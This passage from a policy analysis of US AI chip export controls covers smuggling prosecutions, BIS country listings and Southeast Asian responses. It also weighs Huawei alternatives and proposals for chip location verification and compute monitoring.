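- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand before agents stopped later shipments.
- In December 2025 they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some of them relabeled under an invented brand name.
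- In March 2026 they charged three people connected with Supermicro, including a co-founder, over servers worth about $2.5 billion sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Many of the servers allegedly went on to China, while dummy machines stood in for them during inspections.

The Texas case is worth comparing with the think tank's estimate. At about $23,500 per H100, the price implied by Anthropic's comment on the AI Diffusion Rule, $160 million buys roughly:

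160,000,000 ÷ 23,500 ≈ 6,800 H100s

That is about 5% of the median estimate for 2024, although the scheme ran into 2025. The Supermicro case involves more than 15 times as much money. If the accusations are true, a few very large buyers may matter more than hundreds of people carrying chips in suitcases.

### Catching the trade or moving it

These cases support part of BIS's list. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand appear as transit points, and exporters needed no license to send chips to any of them at the time. As with Megaspeed, BIS would have seen the $2.5 billion order before the first server shipped if a license had been required. Licensing is good at exposing buyers of that size because they have to give a believable explanation for such a large order.

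A country list works less well against people who lie about the goods or the destination. Someone willing to put a false brand name on an H200 can also write "Philippines" on the form instead of "Malaysia" if the Philippines is not on the list. The Carnegie Endowment described smuggling shifting this way after the 2023 controls.

Forcing smugglers to move may still be worthwhile. A smuggler who leaves Malaysia loses warehouses, friendly data centers and customs brokers, and has to find new ones in a place with less server trade to hide in. Each listing therefore makes smuggling harder without ending it. How much harder is unknown, and three weeks after the November rule it was far too early to look for a shift in trade data.

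BIS also loosened its rules when it opened case-by-case review for H200s bound for China. A Chinese company that can buy H200s legally has less reason to buy them from smugglers, but it has as much reason as before to smuggle GB300s, which BIS still reviews under a presumption of denial. If smuggling of older chips falls in 2027, the country list will be only part of the reason.

### Turning to Chinese chips

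A country with a poor grade could also stop trying to improve it and buy chips from China. Malaysia came closest in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that a local project would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026. The minister's office withdrew the statement a day later, after an American official drew attention to it. The trade ministry called the project a private initiative. BIS had warned a week earlier that anyone using Ascend chips risked breaking US law.

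Huawei also offered small batches of an older Ascend chip to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed a deal, Bloomberg reported in July 2025. Four months later the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had licenses for Nvidia's GB300s. Huawei's offers may have been more useful to them in bargaining with Washington than as a source of computing power.

Supply has been the main obstacle to exporting Chinese AI chips. In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. The data centers ByteDance planned in Malaysia could alone hold about 450,000 H100s. But the shortage may not last, because Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The first large clusters of Chinese chips in Southeast Asia would probably belong to Chinese companies, which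 already know the software and are the least likely to get an American license.

Building their own chips would take these countries much longer. In March 2025 Malaysia agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training. That August a Malaysian company unveiled a small AI processor, but it is for devices such as cameras and robots, not for training large models.

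By early December 2026, the governments' public responses to the listing were mostly about keeping access to American chips. Singapore asked for trusted access, and Malaysia asked for names and clarification. This is evidence that the threat of switching to another supplier was still weak, but only in the short run, because a data center planned today will need new chips into the 2030s. A government can cooperate with Washington now and encourage a second supplier for later, and Anwar's defense of Chinese chip investment leaves Malaysia free to do that.

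### What would make a better grade worth the effort

Thailand and India show what helps countries raise a poor grade. Both had a written standard, so their governments could tell when they had met it. Thailand hired foreign experts to recertify its airlines, and the FAA sent its own experts to Mexico. India got its grade back eight days after its final discussions with the FAA, so the ministers who had paid for the new inspectors could show a result.

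Under the chip rules, BIS has published no target that Malaysia could reach. A useful target might require import records, a set number of warehouse inspections a year and an answer to American requests within 30 days. Malaysia could meet all three requirements without taking a position on China, and BIS could check each of them.

The US offers technical help with export controls separately from the list. The State Department has long trained foreign customs and licensing officers, and BIS posts export control officers abroad, but BIS has not said that a listed country could leave the list by using this help. Sharing information would cost even less, and it is the kind of help that Singapore lacked and Malaysia has requested.

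The Secretary of Commerce could presumably remove a country about as quickly as add one, so a prompt upgrade would be easy. But countries have little reason to expect one. Malaysia introduced its permit rule in July 2025, and 16 months later BIS gave it a worse grade. BIS could argue that the permits did not work, and Johari's complaint about missing records makes that plausible. Unless BIS says so, other governments may conclude that tightening their controls will not improve their grades.

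A poor grade also has to hurt people who can get the problem fixed. When Malaysian banks stop lending, data center owners press the government to act, which is roughly what BIS would want. The exemption for American companies weakens that pressure, since much of the investment can continue under American ownership while local companies wait for licenses. Malaysia could end up with busy data centers that few local companies own, without having improved its customs service.

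### Checking the chips instead of the countries

If chips reported their location, BIS could verify what happened to them without grading the countries they went to. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to detect diversion through third countries after a sale, but provide no way to do so.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would fill part of that gap. It would require advanced chips to have some form of location verification before export, starting 180 days after enactment. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorized place or tampered with. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification features. In November 2026, members of Congress were still hoping to attach several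 chip export bills to the annual defense act.

The usual proposal is the signal-timing test that BIS had suggested for approved data centers. A smuggler could make a chip in Shenzhen seem farther from a server in Singapore by delaying its reply, but could not make it seem closer. The smuggler could still extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the server, so the key has to be hard to steal.

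A chip can also fail to respond. If BIS treated every missing response as a warning and 2% of a million exported chips were offline for ordinary reasons, it would have 20,000 false alarms to sort through. Even so, inspectors would know where to start. The method would also have caught the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case, because a dummy server has no key and can't respond in place of the real one.

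The technical obstacle to tracking chips' location is probably smaller than the commercial one. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that lets customers do this, although installation is optional and smugglers would not install it. Chinese regulators had summoned the company that July over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its H20 chips. Buyers in Brazil or Malaysia may also dislike hardware that reports to a foreign government, and Huawei would be willing to sell them alternatives.

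Location checks would not address remote access. To control that, BIS would need to know who the customers are and what they are running. Ansari judges that the billing and usage records cloud providers already keep are usable now, and that customer identity checks are achievable in the near term. On-chip meters that count computations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

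Software can also infer what a cluster is doing from its power use and network traffic. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, it recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but no one had systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their work. BIS would also need to distinguish between kinds of training, because its November rule exempts recommender systems, which companies train too.
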